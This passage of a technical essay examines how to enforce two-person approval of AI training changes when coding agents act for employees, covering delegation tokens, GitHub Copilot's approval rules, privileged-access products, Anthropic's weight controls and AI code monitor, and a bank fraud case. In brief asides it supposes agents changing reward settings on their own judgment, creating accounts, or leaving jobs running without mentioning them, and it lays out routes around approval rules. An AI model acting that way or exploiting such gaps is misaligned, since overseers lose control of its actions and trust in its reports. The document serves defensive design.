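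Biometrics make lending harder, because Ben cannot tell Ana his fingerprint, but they don't rule it out. In WebAuthn, the authenticator does the matching and the server receives only a flag showing that verification succeeded, which is the same for a fingerprint and a PIN. W3C recommends that devices offer more than one method, because some people cannot use a fingerprint reader. If the other method is a PIN, Ben can lend that. He might also store Ana's fingerprint beside his own. To prevent this, the company would have to issue devices that accept only biometrics, record each fingerprint under supervision and prevent anyone from adding more. It would also need another arrangement for staff who can't use these devices.

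The company could instead match fingerprints on its own server to know whose finger it was. But thieves could then steal its fingerprint database, and employees cannot change their fingerprints afterwards. WebAuthn avoids that risk by keeping biometric data away from the server. For a handful of approvers, supervised enrolment on locked devices seems better. No biometric will help with automatic touches, because the right person can also approve without paying attention.

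A supervised location deals with lending more directly. The company could accept approvals for its most dangerous changes only from a terminal in a controlled room, where a guard checks faces at the door and no agent runs on the machine. Google has what it calls panic rooms, which have extra physical access controls and let staff bypass its normal network security. Google uses them for emergencies rather than routine approvals, but the same reasoning applies, because physical control of a place can make up for what a network cannot establish about the person at the other end. Ana could use Ben's key there only if the guard let her pass as Ben, so the conspiracy would need another person. The requirement would delay approvals and be hard on approvers who work elsewhere. It would be too burdensome for everyday code, but reasonable for a few changes a month to the training of a frontier model.

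Penalties are cheaper and apply everywhere. Part 11 requires written policies that hold individuals responsible for actions under their electronic signatures, expressly to deter falsification. If Ben answers for everything his key signs, he takes a risk by lending it, and he cannot excuse himself by blaming his agent. But lending is hard to detect, because the key produces the same signature whether Ana or Ben uses it. The company has to look for other evidence, such as an approval given while Ben's entry badge shows him out of the building. Penalties also work poorly against an approver who expects to gain more from the scheme than his job is worth.

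Most lending is probably less sinister than that, and happens because someone is away, a deadline is close, and their key is within reach. A company that forbids lending should therefore enrol enough deputies, each with their own key, that work can continue when Ben is on holiday.

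## Tracing an agent's request back to the people behind it

A signature from Ben's own key shows that he approved a change, but the approval system also has to know which person requested it. Ana must not approve her own request, and systems usually prevent this by comparing each approver with the requester on record. That check fails if the system records Ana's agent as the requester.

*ContextNest* (2026), a proposal for controlling which documents AI agents may rely on, gives a formal version of this safeguard in which the author of a document version can't publish it. The server enforces the rule, so nobody can bypass it by modifying the program on their own machine. But if Ana's agent wrote the version, the rule allows Ana to publish it because it treats her and her agent as separate parties.

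### Impersonation and delegation

An agent can appear in the records as the user, which is called impersonation, or as itself acting for a named user, which is called delegation. Under impersonation, other systems cannot tell the agent from the user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines both terms. It extends OAuth, a widely used framework for giving a program limited access to someone's account without handing over the password.

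When an agent impersonates a person, the record usually identifies the requester correctly. If Ana's agent submits a change as Ana, the ordinary check stops her from approving it. The problem is with approvals. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) measures it at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup where Manji is technical lead. The company's coding agents had no GitHub accounts of their own and used people's. From 3 October to 16 October 2026, excluding automatic dependency updates, the team merged 263 changes into its main branch, all with an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 cases, the only such approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. Some of these sessions passed on Manji's decision and others made their own, but neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which.

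Delegation fixes that by making agents' approvals easy to reject, but it brings back the problem with α(v) unless the system also reads the user's name. An approval system therefore has to identify who is acting when it checks an approval, and on whose behalf they are acting when it checks a request.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only about 22% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. About 46% run agents on shared keys, which may identify neither the agent nor the user, and the rest let agents inherit human credentials. In August 2026, NIST called for agents to have their own identifiers, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them.

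### What a delegation token records

In a token exchange, a program asks an authorisation server for a new token. It presents a subject token, which identifies the person it is asking on behalf of, and may add an actor token, which identifies the party that will act. If it presents both, the server can issue a token that names the subject in a field called "sub" and the actor in one called "act". Without an actor token, delegation is impossible and the result is impersonation.

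Suppose Ana starts session 1, which starts session 2 to write the change. If the server records each step, session 2's token contains:

```
sub: ana
act:
  sub: session-2
  act:
    sub: session-1
```

The outermost actor is the one making the request now, and earlier actors are nested inside it. The approval system only has to read the first line to exclude Ana.

Tracing a request is harder when a second person is involved, because an actor can also be a human. In one of the standard's examples, an administrator acts for a user. If Carla, acting for Ana, had started session 1, Carla's name would be nested below the sessions. Jones and colleagues describe nested actors as "informational only" and forbid systems from considering them in access decisions. An approval system that followed this rule strictly would exclude Ana from approving the request but might let Carla approve it.

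*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual draft, would let an organisation apply its own policy to nested actors, but it warns that the server issuing the latest token has not necessarily authenticated them. McGuinness also finds that the token's subject field, "sub", routinely holds service accounts and AI agents as well as people. The draft adds a label for the type of entity. *HDP* (2026), which proposes an append-only record of human delegation, also criticises the standard for having no way to tie an authorisation specifically to a human. If "sub" contains "training-service", the trail does not lead back to Ana.

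Sub-agents make the record longer and harder to trust. South argues that the system at the end of a chain must be able to verify every step back to the original user, and that permissions should narrow at each step. Token exchange can narrow permissions, but it has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain across several exchanges, according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). The draft offers six sets of rules. Some reveal only part of the chain, which may help privacy, but an approval system would need the whole chain.

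*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposal, would list each step in the delegation with its delegator, recipient, time, permissions and the server that vouched for it. The receiving system would check that each step's recipient is the next step's delegator, which would reveal any missing step. As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues knew of no deployed standard for verifying chains of several steps.

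Organisations already have a general duty to link programs to the people they act for. FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication*, a page from the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, includes control IA-2 from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. The control requires an organisation to identify each user uniquely and to associate that identity "with processes acting on behalf of those users". An agent session is such a process, so the organisation should be able to trace session 2 to Ana.

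IA-2 does not specify how to do this, and it seems to allow impersonation, since an agent running under Ana's login is also associated with her. It is even weaker for groups. The accompanying discussion, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 IA-2 Mappings*, notes that processes also run on behalf of groups and says organisations "may" require individual identification within group accounts. Organisations that use a two-person rule must require it.

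### Finding everyone to exclude

The approval system must exclude everyone who started the work or materially steered it from approving it. A person materially steers the work if a session follows their instruction and this changes the submitted action. For example, choosing a reward weight counts as material steering, but correcting a typo in a comment doesn't. The following procedure finds the people to exclude.

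1. Put the session that submitted the change on a list, and start an empty set X of excluded people.
2. Take a session off the list. Add to X everyone who started it, materially steered it or edited the change by hand.
3. Add to the list every session that started this one, gave it instructions or supplied part of the change, unless the procedure has already examined it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty. If the records don't show who or what started a session, refuse the request.
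5. Remove everyone in X from the eligible approvers. If too few remain, the request waits until the company finds more.

X contains people, not accounts, so the system first uses the enrolment records to match each account to its owner.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan can approve changes to the reward settings, and each change needs two approvals from people other than the requester. Ana asks agent session 1 to make the model's answers more concise. Session 1 starts session 2, which doubles the weight on brevity and submits the change. If the approval system checks only the change's author, it identifies session 2 as the requester and leaves all four people eligible to approve, including Ana.

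The procedure begins with session 2. No person instructed it, but session 1 started it, so session 1 goes on the list. Ana started session 1, so she goes into X. The list is now empty, and Ben, Carla and Dan can approve. The result would be the same with a dozen layers of sub-agents, as long as every session has a record of what started it.

Now suppose session 2 had first planned to raise the weight by half, but Carla saw the plan and told the session to double the weight instead. Carla joins X, so both Ben and Dan must approve. The token still shows only Ana and the two sessions, because Carla gave session 2 an instruction but no authority. A delegation chain records who passed on permission, but people can also influence a session through chat messages, tickets and shared files, so step 2 needs session logs as well as tokens.

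Manji's study gives some idea of how well such logs work. Manji searched the saved transcripts of agent sessions for commands that approved or merged changes and matched them to GitHub's records. A hand check of 30 matches found one error. But the coding tool deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so they covered only about the last month of the twelve-week study. They were also stored on Manji's own machine. Such records are good enough for someone honestly examining their own work, but a company enforcing a two-person rule has to copy the logs, as the agents work, to a place where the requester cannot edit them.

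A single chain is also a poor fit for work with input from several people and sessions. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes storing delegations as a graph, which the access-control system checks whenever an agent tries to act. Step 3 could follow the links in such a graph if the graph also recorded instructions.

When it is unclear whether someone materially steered the work, it is safer to exclude them and risk a delay than to let them approve what may be their own work. But exclusion can be abused. If Ana expects Ben to object, she could disqualify him by inviting him to give the agent a suggestion. Ben's approval should therefore not count towards the required number, but he should still be able to block the change.

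### GitHub's rule for its Copilot agent

GitHub's rule for its Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, is a simple version of this procedure that excludes one person. Copilot submits its proposed changes, called a pull request, under its own name. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) says the company treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, GitHub also names the developer who assigned the task as co-author, so the record shows both the agent and the person it acted for.

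Since GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval, a change that Ana requests in a repository requiring two approvals needs both from her colleagues. The rule was stricter during Copilot's public preview, when, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, people who had assigned an issue to Copilot could not approve the resulting pull request. Microsoft's page still describes that rule. By May 2026, GitHub let requesters approve but didn't count their approval, and its September 2026 page describes the same policy. Both versions require approval from the same number of other people.

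A repository can also require approval of the most recent push, meaning the latest batch of edits, so that no one can collect approvals and then add unreviewed code. According to an earlier version of the documentation, the final push to a Copilot pull request then needs n + 1 approvals, where n is the usual number. Approval from the person who made the original request still doesn't count, but if someone else asked Copilot for the latest edits, that person's approval can count.

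Suppose n is 2. Ana makes the request, Ben comments on the result, and Copilot rewrites the change in response. The final push needs three approvals, so Ben must approve it along with Carla and Dan, who weren't involved in the change. The procedure above would exclude Ben but still require Carla and Dan, so both rules require two uninvolved people.

GitHub's rule and the procedure differ in other cases. If no reviewer steered Copilot, GitHub's rule requires three uninvolved approvers, while the procedure requires only two. If Ben and Carla each had Copilot rewrite something, GitHub's rule would apparently accept approvals from Ben, Carla and Dan, although only Dan was uninvolved. Under the procedure, the change would wait until the company found another uninvolved approver.

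The September 2026 page doesn't mention the extra approval, so a company that depends on it should test how its own repositories behave.

The page also covers only the cloud agent. The rule doesn't mention other companies' agents or other forms of Copilot, such as GitHub's command-line tool and desktop app, which can work on files on the user's machine. If a local agent submits a change under Ana's login, she is the author, so a requirement for approval by someone other than the author already excludes her. But if the agent uses a separate bot account, the bot is the author, and the published rule wouldn't discount Ana's approval. The company would have to add its own check before the merge.

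### When a reviewer's comment changes the code

In an ordinary review, Ben suggests an improvement and Ana decides whether to adopt it. If he mentions Copilot in a comment instead, by default it pushes its edits straight to the branch that holds the proposed change, and no other person has to accept the suggestion first. If he writes "set the weight to 3", he is in effect the author of that line.

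The evidence is easy to find because GitHub adds an event to the pull request's timeline when a comment starts a new Copilot session. Only people with write access can steer Copilot this way. The timeline event could identify Ben in step 2, though someone would still have to judge whether his comment materially changed the code.

Excluding Ben may discourage reviewers from making suggestions, since they would lose their vote by doing so. For most code, GitHub's extra approval seems a fair compromise, because it counts Ben's approval but also requires another person's. For reward settings, the company could have reviewers send their objections to Ana instead of the agent. If Ben warns her that the new weight may reward curt answers, and she then tells the agent to lower it, she has made the decision and he can still approve. He is less independent of the change than before, but so is any reviewer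 whose advice the author takes.

### Shared and scheduled agents

Some agents belong to a team and take instructions in a group chat. OAuth was designed for a program acting for one person, and South reports that no popular protocol supports shared agents. South worries mainly about confidentiality. For example, a finance chief's agent might answer a question in the chat with salary data that the others are not allowed to see. Shared agents also put approvals at risk, because if five people instruct the agent and its token identifies only the finance chief, the other four look uninvolved.

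If Ana and Ben both steer such an agent and the log records who sent each message, the procedure excludes both, leaving Carla and Dan as possible approvers. If the log identifies the sender only as "the training team", the system has to exclude everyone who could have given the instruction, which might be every qualified approver in the company. Recording who sent each message is much easier than finding approvers from outside the team.

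A scheduled agent may act when nobody is instructing it. Suppose Ana set one up last spring to adjust the reward weights every Sunday night based on the latest test results. She may not remember that the agent exists, but she wrote the instructions that led it to submit a change, so the procedure should bar her from approving that change. It should also bar anyone who has materially altered those instructions since and whoever is now responsible for the agent.

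An agent's tokens may not identify any of the people behind its request. South recommends giving long-running agents a durable identity, separate from that of the person who started them, because a token tied to that person's login would expire too soon. This is practical, but it makes it easier to lose track of the person. Ibrahim and Li require every agent to act under a user's delegation, which can carry conditions such as an expiry time. The company could apply this by letting each schedule lapse after a month unless a named employee renews it. Whoever renews it would count as the requester for everything the agent proposes under that schedule until the next renewal. If Ana wrote the schedule and Ben renewed it, the procedure would exclude both from approving those proposals.

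If nobody renews the schedule after Ana leaves the company, the agent should lose its access. Closing her account may not be enough, because under Jones and colleagues' standard, cancelling an old token does not automatically cancel the new ones a program obtained with it. The approval system should therefore check for a current renewal each time the agent submits a change.

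## How privileged access systems require a second person

An administrator who can reset any password or stop any server can do a lot of damage quickly, and so can an attacker who takes over the administrator's account. Many companies therefore keep these powers out of everyday accounts and grant them to staff for a short time, often after a second person agrees. Privileged access management systems grant, limit and record the use of powerful accounts. Their manuals show what ordinary commercial software already does to ensure that two people agree.

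### One request from start to finish

Suppose run 17 has stalled and Ana needs administrator rights on the computer cluster that trains the model. A typical system handles her request as follows.

1. Ana signs in as herself, chooses the role she needs, and gives a reason and a length of time, such as one hour to restart run 17.
2. The system looks up who may approve that role and sends them the request.
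3. Ben reads it and approves or refuses, often with a written reason of his own.
4. If he approves, the system gives Ana the role, or connects her to the cluster itself so that she never learns the password. Many products record what she does, as a video of her screen or a log of her commands.
5. After an hour, the system takes the role away. If Ana still needs it, she has to ask again.

Ana's account has no special privileges between requests, so a thief who steals it then gains little. The recording lets someone compare what she did with the reason she gave.

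Products differ in how final an approver's decision is. Entra Privileged Identity Management (PIM) controls administrator roles in Microsoft's cloud services. According to Microsoft, the first approver to respond settles the request, which expires if nobody responds within 24 hours. Senior administrators are notified when the role becomes active and can remove it. BeyondTrust's *Configure Approvals* describes a product in which a second approver can override an approval with a denial, but no one can overturn a denial. Nobody can deny a request once the access window has begun, so if the window opens immediately, a second approver has no time to override the approval.

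BeyondTrust also lets a company set different numbers of approvers for viewing a password and for opening a remote session. This is sensible because Ana can remember a password after her hour is up and still use it unless the system has changed it.

### The NIST control and its advice on rotation

The standard American statement of the two-person rule for computer systems is control AC-3(2) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). It requires an organisation to enforce "dual authorization", also known as two-person control, for the privileged commands and other actions the organisation selects. Two authorised people must approve each of these actions before it runs.

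The word "individuals" is better than "accounts", but AC-3(2) gives no method for telling two individuals apart. It also lets each organization choose which actions the control covers, so an AI company could require two people to approve deleting backups but not changing reward settings, and still comply.

NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty of approval to reduce the risk of collusion. If the same two people approve every change, a dishonest requester knows whom to recruit and has months to do it. A published monthly rota helps only partly, because the requester can wait until two accomplices are on duty together. Drawing two approvers at random after the requester submits the change works better. If six people qualify and two of them are accomplices, there are 15 possible pairs, so the chance of drawing both accomplices is one in 15. Every other pair includes at least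 one honest colleague. The system must also prevent the requester from repeatedly withdrawing and resubmitting the request to get the pair they want.

A system that notifies every approver and accepts the first answers loses this benefit. If a request needs one approval and six people can give it, Ana needs only one accomplice who answers before the others. A longer list of approvers helps when people are on holiday, but it also gives her more people to try.

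### Three systems compared

PIM is one of three well-documented systems that can require a second person. Another is HashiCorp's Vault, which stores passwords, keys and other secrets and supplies them to people and programs. When a "control group" protects a secret, Vault answers a request for it with a temporary token instead, which works only after the required people have authorised it, according to HashiCorp's *Use control groups for authorization*. The third is Multi-party approval from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. An administrator appoints a team of approvers and sets how many must agree before a protected operation runs, according to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*.

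| | Microsoft PIM | HashiCorp Vault control groups | AWS multi-party approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can requesters approve their own requests? | No | The manual gives no rule | AWS advises against it but states no technical block |
| Who counts as a different approver? | Any listed approver except the requester | A member of the group that the policy names | Another user on the approval team |
| Can software approve? | Not under its own identity | Apparently, if its identity is in the group | Approvers are directory users who vote in a web portal |
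| Who can change the approver list? | Administrators with rights over the role's settings | Administrators who edit policies and groups | An administrator proposes, and the team must approve |

Not every system bans self-approval. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends that each user be only a requester, an administrator or an approver. If a company ignores this advice and Ana can both request and vote, the minimum threshold of two approvals may guarantee only her own and one colleague's. The company can require two people besides her by keeping requesters off the approval team or raising the threshold to three.

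A company using Vault should test whether it prevents people from approving their own requests before relying on it to do so. OpenBao, an open-source offshoot of Vault, explicitly requires a different manager to approve a manager's request, unless the company changes the default. In a One Identity product, requesters can approve their own requests until the company sets a parameter to stop them.

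One of HashiCorp's sample policies requires two approvals from "managers" or "leads" and one from "superusers", but two people can meet it instead of three, because a single authorisation from someone in both the managers and superusers groups counts towards both requirements. In PIM, one approver decides each request, and Microsoft's manual says that multi-step approvals aren't supported, so PIM alone cannot enforce the AI company's rule of two approvers besides the requester. None of the three manuals describes a check against personnel records, so a person with two accounts on an approver list could count twice.

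Only Microsoft directly addresses software approvers, barring service principals (the identities that programs use in its directory) from approving requests. But its manual also shows how to approve a request by sending a short message to a programming interface, with "Trusted User" as the sample justification. An agent holding Ben's login token could apparently send that message as Ben. In Vault, every approval is a call to such an interface. In HashiCorp's tutorial, approvers get permission to make that call. Vault also issues identities to programs, so a company using it has to keep those identities out of the approver group.

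Since February 2026, an approver who votes in the AWS portal must also enter a six-digit code sent by email (AWS, 2026). The code expires after ten minutes, and the approver has three attempts to enter it. This would stop an agent that can use Ben's portal session but not his mailbox, though many assistants have access to both.

The AWS service is also limited to a list of operations on AWS's own products, which AWS sets and occasionally extends. In April 2026, AWS added the importing of root certificates, which determine whose digital signatures a payment system trusts. Even people who already have permission to import these certificates now need approval to do so (AWS, 2026). An AI company could not add "change the reward weight" to AWS's list, so it would have to build a similar check into its own training software.

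### Ways around the rule

The number of people that a rule really requires depends on the easiest way around it. Suppose an approved action takes N_approve people, including the requester. Changing the rule takes N_edit people, taking over the approvers' accounts takes N_reset, and using emergency access takes N_emergency. The smallest group that can carry out the action is then

min(N_approve, N_edit, N_reset, N_emergency).

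If a change to the reward settings requires three people but one administrator can edit the approver list, that administrator can make the change alone. Security staff have long known about weak points like this, and each has a standard remedy.

Shared accounts make it hard to hold anyone accountable, so NIST's control AC-2(9) permits them only under conditions the organisation has set. Where a machine has a single administrator account, the usual remedy is to have each administrator sign in to the privileged access system with their own account. The system then connects them to the shared account, records that they were using it, and changes the password afterwards.

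Emergency access, often called "break-glass" access after the glass over a fire alarm, lets someone skip approval when waiting would be dangerous. NIST's control AC-3(10) allows such an override in defined circumstances, such as a threat to human life, and requires an audit record. Companies often set up a separate account for this and keep its credentials sealed. Using the account alerts several people, and somebody reviews the session afterwards.

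A review after the fact can come too late, so the exception for emergencies should be as small as possible. Few emergencies in model training require an immediate change to a reward setting. Stopping a run that has gone wrong may be urgent, so the company could let any one engineer pause a run while still requiring full approval to change it.

Missing approvers create emergencies, because people start looking for a bypass when nobody answers. AWS counts approvers as inactive after they miss two requests. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to run test approvals to find out who still responds, according to AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026). A team must have at least three members, and AWS recommends requiring fewer approvals than the team has members, so that one absence doesn't block approval.

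If too few active members remain, the team cannot even approve replacements. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting*, the company must then send AWS a new list of approvers and a statement of the business impact, and AWS decides whether to restore the team. Some recovery process like this is necessary, but a person who could deceive the support staff might use it to install new approvers without the old ones' consent.

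A more everyday danger is that an administrator who can reset Ben's password can sign in as Ben and approve. To prevent this, AWS's *Set up Multi-party approval* strongly recommends keeping approvers' identities in an outside system that the administrator of AWS's sign-in service can't control. But whoever runs the outside system could also reset Ben's password. AWS introduced the emailed code specifically to stop administrators from impersonating approvers. That fails if the same administrator also controls the company's email, because they can reset the password and then read the code.

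Resetting Ben's password, like replacing a security key, should take two people, and the company should notify him through a channel that neither of them controls. It could also suspend his approval rights for a day after any reset to give him time to object. Under NIST's control on separation of duties, AC-5, the people who administer access should not also administer the audit logs, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*. An administrator who did both could reset Ben's password and delete the evidence.

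### Putting the rule under the rule

An administrator willing to help Ana could add a spare account of hers to the approver list, let her use it to approve her own change, and remove it that evening. To prevent this, every change to the approval rule should meet the same requirement as enrolment, which is that it take at least as many people as approval does. This includes changes to the number of approvals and to the list of actions that need them.

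AWS builds this in and calls its active approval teams "self-protecting". AWS's *Update an approval team* describes the following steps for an administrator to change a team.

1. The administrator drafts the change, which may alter the members or the threshold.
2. The existing team has 24 hours to approve it. Silence counts as a refusal.
3. If the change adds approvers, every new one must accept an invitation within another 24 hours.
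4. The new arrangement takes effect. Until then, the old team and the old threshold remain in force.

Any change to the approval rule must therefore be approved under the existing rule, so an administrator cannot lower the threshold and then use the lower threshold to approve the reduction. An active team must also approve its own deletion, according to AWS's *Multi-party approval* (2025). The team must also approve detaching a protected backup vault from it, which would otherwise be a simple way to bypass the rule without changing it.

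The team's self-protection does not cover its creation. An administrator chooses the first approvers and the threshold, and the team becomes active once everyone invited accepts. If the administrator invites three accounts that he controls, the self-protection will defend this fake team against everyone else. Creating a team therefore needs the same safeguards as enrolment.

PIM and Vault leave more of this to the customer. In PIM, the approver list is a setting, and a user named Rahozhkin described on Microsoft's support forum in 2024 setting the approvers through an API request. Tenable's *5.3.5 (L1) Ensure approval is required for Privileged Role Administrator activation* recommends requiring approval before anyone activates the role that can assign all the others. A second person then approves the administrator's use of the role but not each change made with it, so the administrator can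 make several changes that the approver never saw.

PIM also accepts a group as the approver, so anyone who can add members to the group can create approvers. A company can prevent this by requiring approval to join the group. Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners* describes the same bans on self-approval and software approvers for these requests.

In Vault, an administrator writes the policy that contains the rule and decides who belongs to the approver group. HashiCorp's *Vault Control Group Authorisations Failing across Namespaces* shows how ordinary it is to edit that policy. Its fix for a rule that has stopped working is to change the policy so that it identifies the group by number instead of name. The next line of the same policy sets how many approvals are required. One remedy is to keep these policies in a code repository where every change needs two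 reviewers, and to prevent anyone from applying a policy by hand.

However many layers of approval a company adds, somebody operates the machine that enforces them. Staff who run their company's own approval server may be able to replace its software. AWS's customers cannot rewrite AWS's service, so an outside operator removes that option from insiders, at the price of having to trust the operator. (Executives who can simply order an administrator to help are a different problem, which no setting solves.)

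### Anthropic's control over model weights

Some AI companies already use a second person to protect their models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published in May 2025 with the release of its Claude Opus 4 model, describes one such system. The system protects model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model elsewhere. An employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification, and get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

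Anthropic expected this to make a compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights. It claimed less protection against dishonest staff. The security standard covered "basic" insiders, defined as people with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. It excluded state-compromised insiders and "sophisticated" insiders, who have persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access.

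By these definitions, everyone who can use the two-party system to reach the weights is a sophisticated insider. The second party may still stop a dishonest colleague, but the standard did not require Anthropic to show that it would. When Anthropic announced the protections, it listed better defences against more sophisticated insiders as future work.

The 2025 system also had a different purpose from an approval rule for training, since an engineer might edit a reward setting without asking to see the weights, which the training software can already access. For repositories holding weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic also required additional reviews of some changes, cryptographic signatures on all changes, and designated owners for critical parts. It did not say that every change to a model's training needed two people.

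Anthropic's later *Risk Report* (February 2026) goes a little further, describing a requirement that a second employee approve requests for model weights "and other sensitive resources". Anthropic does not name the other resources, which might include the reward settings, and it redacted part of the accompanying note for public safety. Sophisticated insiders were still out of scope, because defending against them required more security investment than Anthropic had yet made.

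The same report describes an AI monitor that compares the stated purpose of a code change with its actual effects. Anthropic notes that this mainly helps with infrastructure code, since research code enters the main codebase less consistently. Code that shapes training could be either kind. A company that wants to show that two people approve changes to training would have to name those changes explicitly, wherever the files are.

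### An hour of access for a person and for an agent

Much of privileged access management suits agents. Like Ana, an agent should have no standing privileges, and the rules about who may approve its requests don't depend on how fast it works.

Time limits on access rely on how little one person can do in the time allowed. If Ben gives Ana an hour on the training cluster and she runs one command a minute, he has allowed about 60 commands. If she instead starts 12 agent sessions that each run a command every second, the same approval covers 43,200. To hold those agents to 60 commands, the window would have to close after five seconds.

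Ben approved the hour of access so that Ana could restart run 17. If the role also lets her edit reward settings, one of her agents can change them during that hour, either because Ana told it to or because it decided that the old settings had caused the stall. Requiring Ana to sign in again every hour, as Anthropic does for its privileged cloud identities, limits how long a thief can use her credentials, but her agents can still do anything the role allows in the meantime.

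Recording has a similar weakness, because somebody has to read the record. Anthropic's figures from February 2026 show that, for more than 90% of its employees, an AI supervisor examined at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that the company's coding agent produced. The supervisor flagged around 10,000 items a week, which other AI systems filtered and summarised. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 of the transcripts each week.

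Asking a person to confirm each command doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic's coding agent usually asked users to confirm commands outside their approved list. The company found this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost every command was harmless and people had stopped being careful. Most users had also set the agent to make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

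It is better to approve a single operation than a period of access. In AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, the approvers see who made the request and which operation it is for. Once enough of them agree, AWS runs that operation automatically, provided the requester still has permission for it. Ben could approve "restart run 17" in the same way, without giving Ana's agents any other access.

Some work takes more than one operation. If nobody knows why run 17 stalled, Ana's agents may have to try a dozen things. The company can grant a role that lets them read logs and restart jobs but excludes reward settings, training data and the approval system. It can also cap the number of changes, for example by making the agents stop and ask after 20.

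The effects of an agent's access may continue after the role expires. During the hour, the agent might create a new account, schedule a job for the weekend or obtain a token that outlasts the role. A person could do the same, but an agent may do it as a routine step in its task and never mention it. When the hour ends, the system should stop the sessions that used the role, cancel any credentials they obtained, and list anything they left running so that Ben and Ana can check it.

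## Sock-puppet approvers

A sock-puppet approver is an identity that looks independent, but the requester or the requester's agent controls it. For example, Ana might use a spare account to approve her own change. The requester may also borrow a real colleague's credentials, use authority that a colleague delegated and never withdrew, or invent a person.

### Puppets and accomplices

Suppose Ana wants to triple a reward weight, and an approval arrives from Ben's account. If Ana used Ben's key and PIN to approve the change herself, his account is a sock puppet. If Ben approved it because she promised him money, he colluded. If he approved it without reading it, he was careless. If he read it but relied on something false, such as a fake test result or a screen that showed a different change, Ana deceived him.

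The approval is worthless in all four cases, and the log may look the same. But with a sock puppet, Ana is the only person who could have refused. An accomplice can back out, demand more money or confess. A careless colleague may happen to read the one change that matters, and a deceived one may spot the lie. Ana can make a sock puppet approve every time, so she can use it for years without trusting anybody.

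Some cases involve both collusion and a sock puppet. If Ben knowingly lends Ana his key for a fraud, he is colluding, but his account also becomes her sock puppet, because she can then approve any number of changes without asking him again. Ben's lunchtime agent was not Ana's sock puppet, because she didn't control it. It would become one if she could tell it what to approve, for instance by sending Ben a message that the agent reads and obeys.

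### Borrowed passwords at Punjab National Bank

In early 2018, Punjab National Bank, a large state-controlled lender in India, disclosed that one of its Mumbai branches had for years issued guarantees without proper security. These guarantees, called letters of undertaking, let a customer borrow from a bank abroad. If the customer didn't repay, Punjab National Bank had to. The branch sent them over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. The guarantees benefited companies linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi and his uncle Mehul Choksi, who both deny wrongdoing.

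Under the bank's maker-and-checker rule, sending a SWIFT message took two people, according to The Quint's *PNB Adopts Strict SWIFT Controls After Nirav Modi Fraud Case*. But Firstpost's *PNB fraud* (2018), a Reuters report based on court documents and interviews with bank executives, describes how a deputy manager, Gokulnath Shetty, logged in with passwords that let him both send and review messages. In at least some instances, a more junior official could do the same. A senior executive told Reuters that sharing passwords was not best practice but happened when branches were busy.

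If the passwords belonged to two employees, the bank's records showed two people, p(c1) and p(c2), but one person controlled both credentials, so h(c1) = h(c2). The Tribune reported that Shetty told investigators he had illegally obtained a high-level SWIFT password and shared it with other employees and with directors of Modi's company. If he did, the people who gained from the guarantees could have helped authorise them. However, this is a newspaper's account of what a man in custody told the police, and Shetty's lawyer has said his client is not guilty.

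The junior official, however, told the court that he had only typed the messages, as maker, on Shetty's instructions, according to Free Press Journal's *PNB Fraud Case*. If so, two people did take part, but one of them worked much as an agent session would. The procedure for tracing requests would list Shetty as someone who steered the messages and bar him from approving them, whoever typed them.

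#### The sum and the state of the evidence

The reported amounts differ because they cover different sets of transactions. The bank's first complaint concerned eight guarantees worth about $44 million. It then found 150 unpaid guarantees to Modi's firms, worth 64.98 billion rupees (about $1.015 billion), according to *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi* (Goozée, 2022), a London court's judgment on India's request to extradite Modi. A Bombay High Court bail order, *Gokulnath Raghu Shetty vs Central Bureau Of Investigation And Anr* (Karnik, 2024), gives the same sum in rupees. Its companion order, *Gokulnath Raghu Shetty vs. Central Bureau of Investigation* (Karnik, 2024), puts the guarantees and letters of credit in the Choksi case at 70.81 billion rupees. The two cases total 135.79 billion rupees, or about $2.1 billion at the exchange rate implied by Goozée's figures.

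A larger figure, about $3.73 billion, covers all 1,214 guarantees that investigators say the branch fraudulently issued to Modi's firms between 2011 and 2017, according to *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (Gujarathi, 2025), a ruling by a special court in Mumbai. Much of this money was never outstanding at the same time, because the firms used new guarantees to repay loans raised on old ones, a structure Goozée called "Ponzi-like".

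Goozée found enough evidence for a court to convict Modi of conspiring to defraud the bank, though this finding is not itself a conviction. Modi's lawyers argued that the bank had knowingly given his firms unsecured credit for years. Goozée thought this implausible given the size of the debt, and saw concealment as the only reasonable explanation for the branch's failure to record the guarantees in the bank's main ledger. In India, the court had still not framed charges against Shetty by February 2024, six years after his arrest.

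Goozée's findings cover missing ledger entries and missing security, but not passwords. The evidence about who logged in as whom comes from press accounts of the investigation, so it is weaker than the evidence for the guarantees and their value.

#### Checks that could have exposed the fraud

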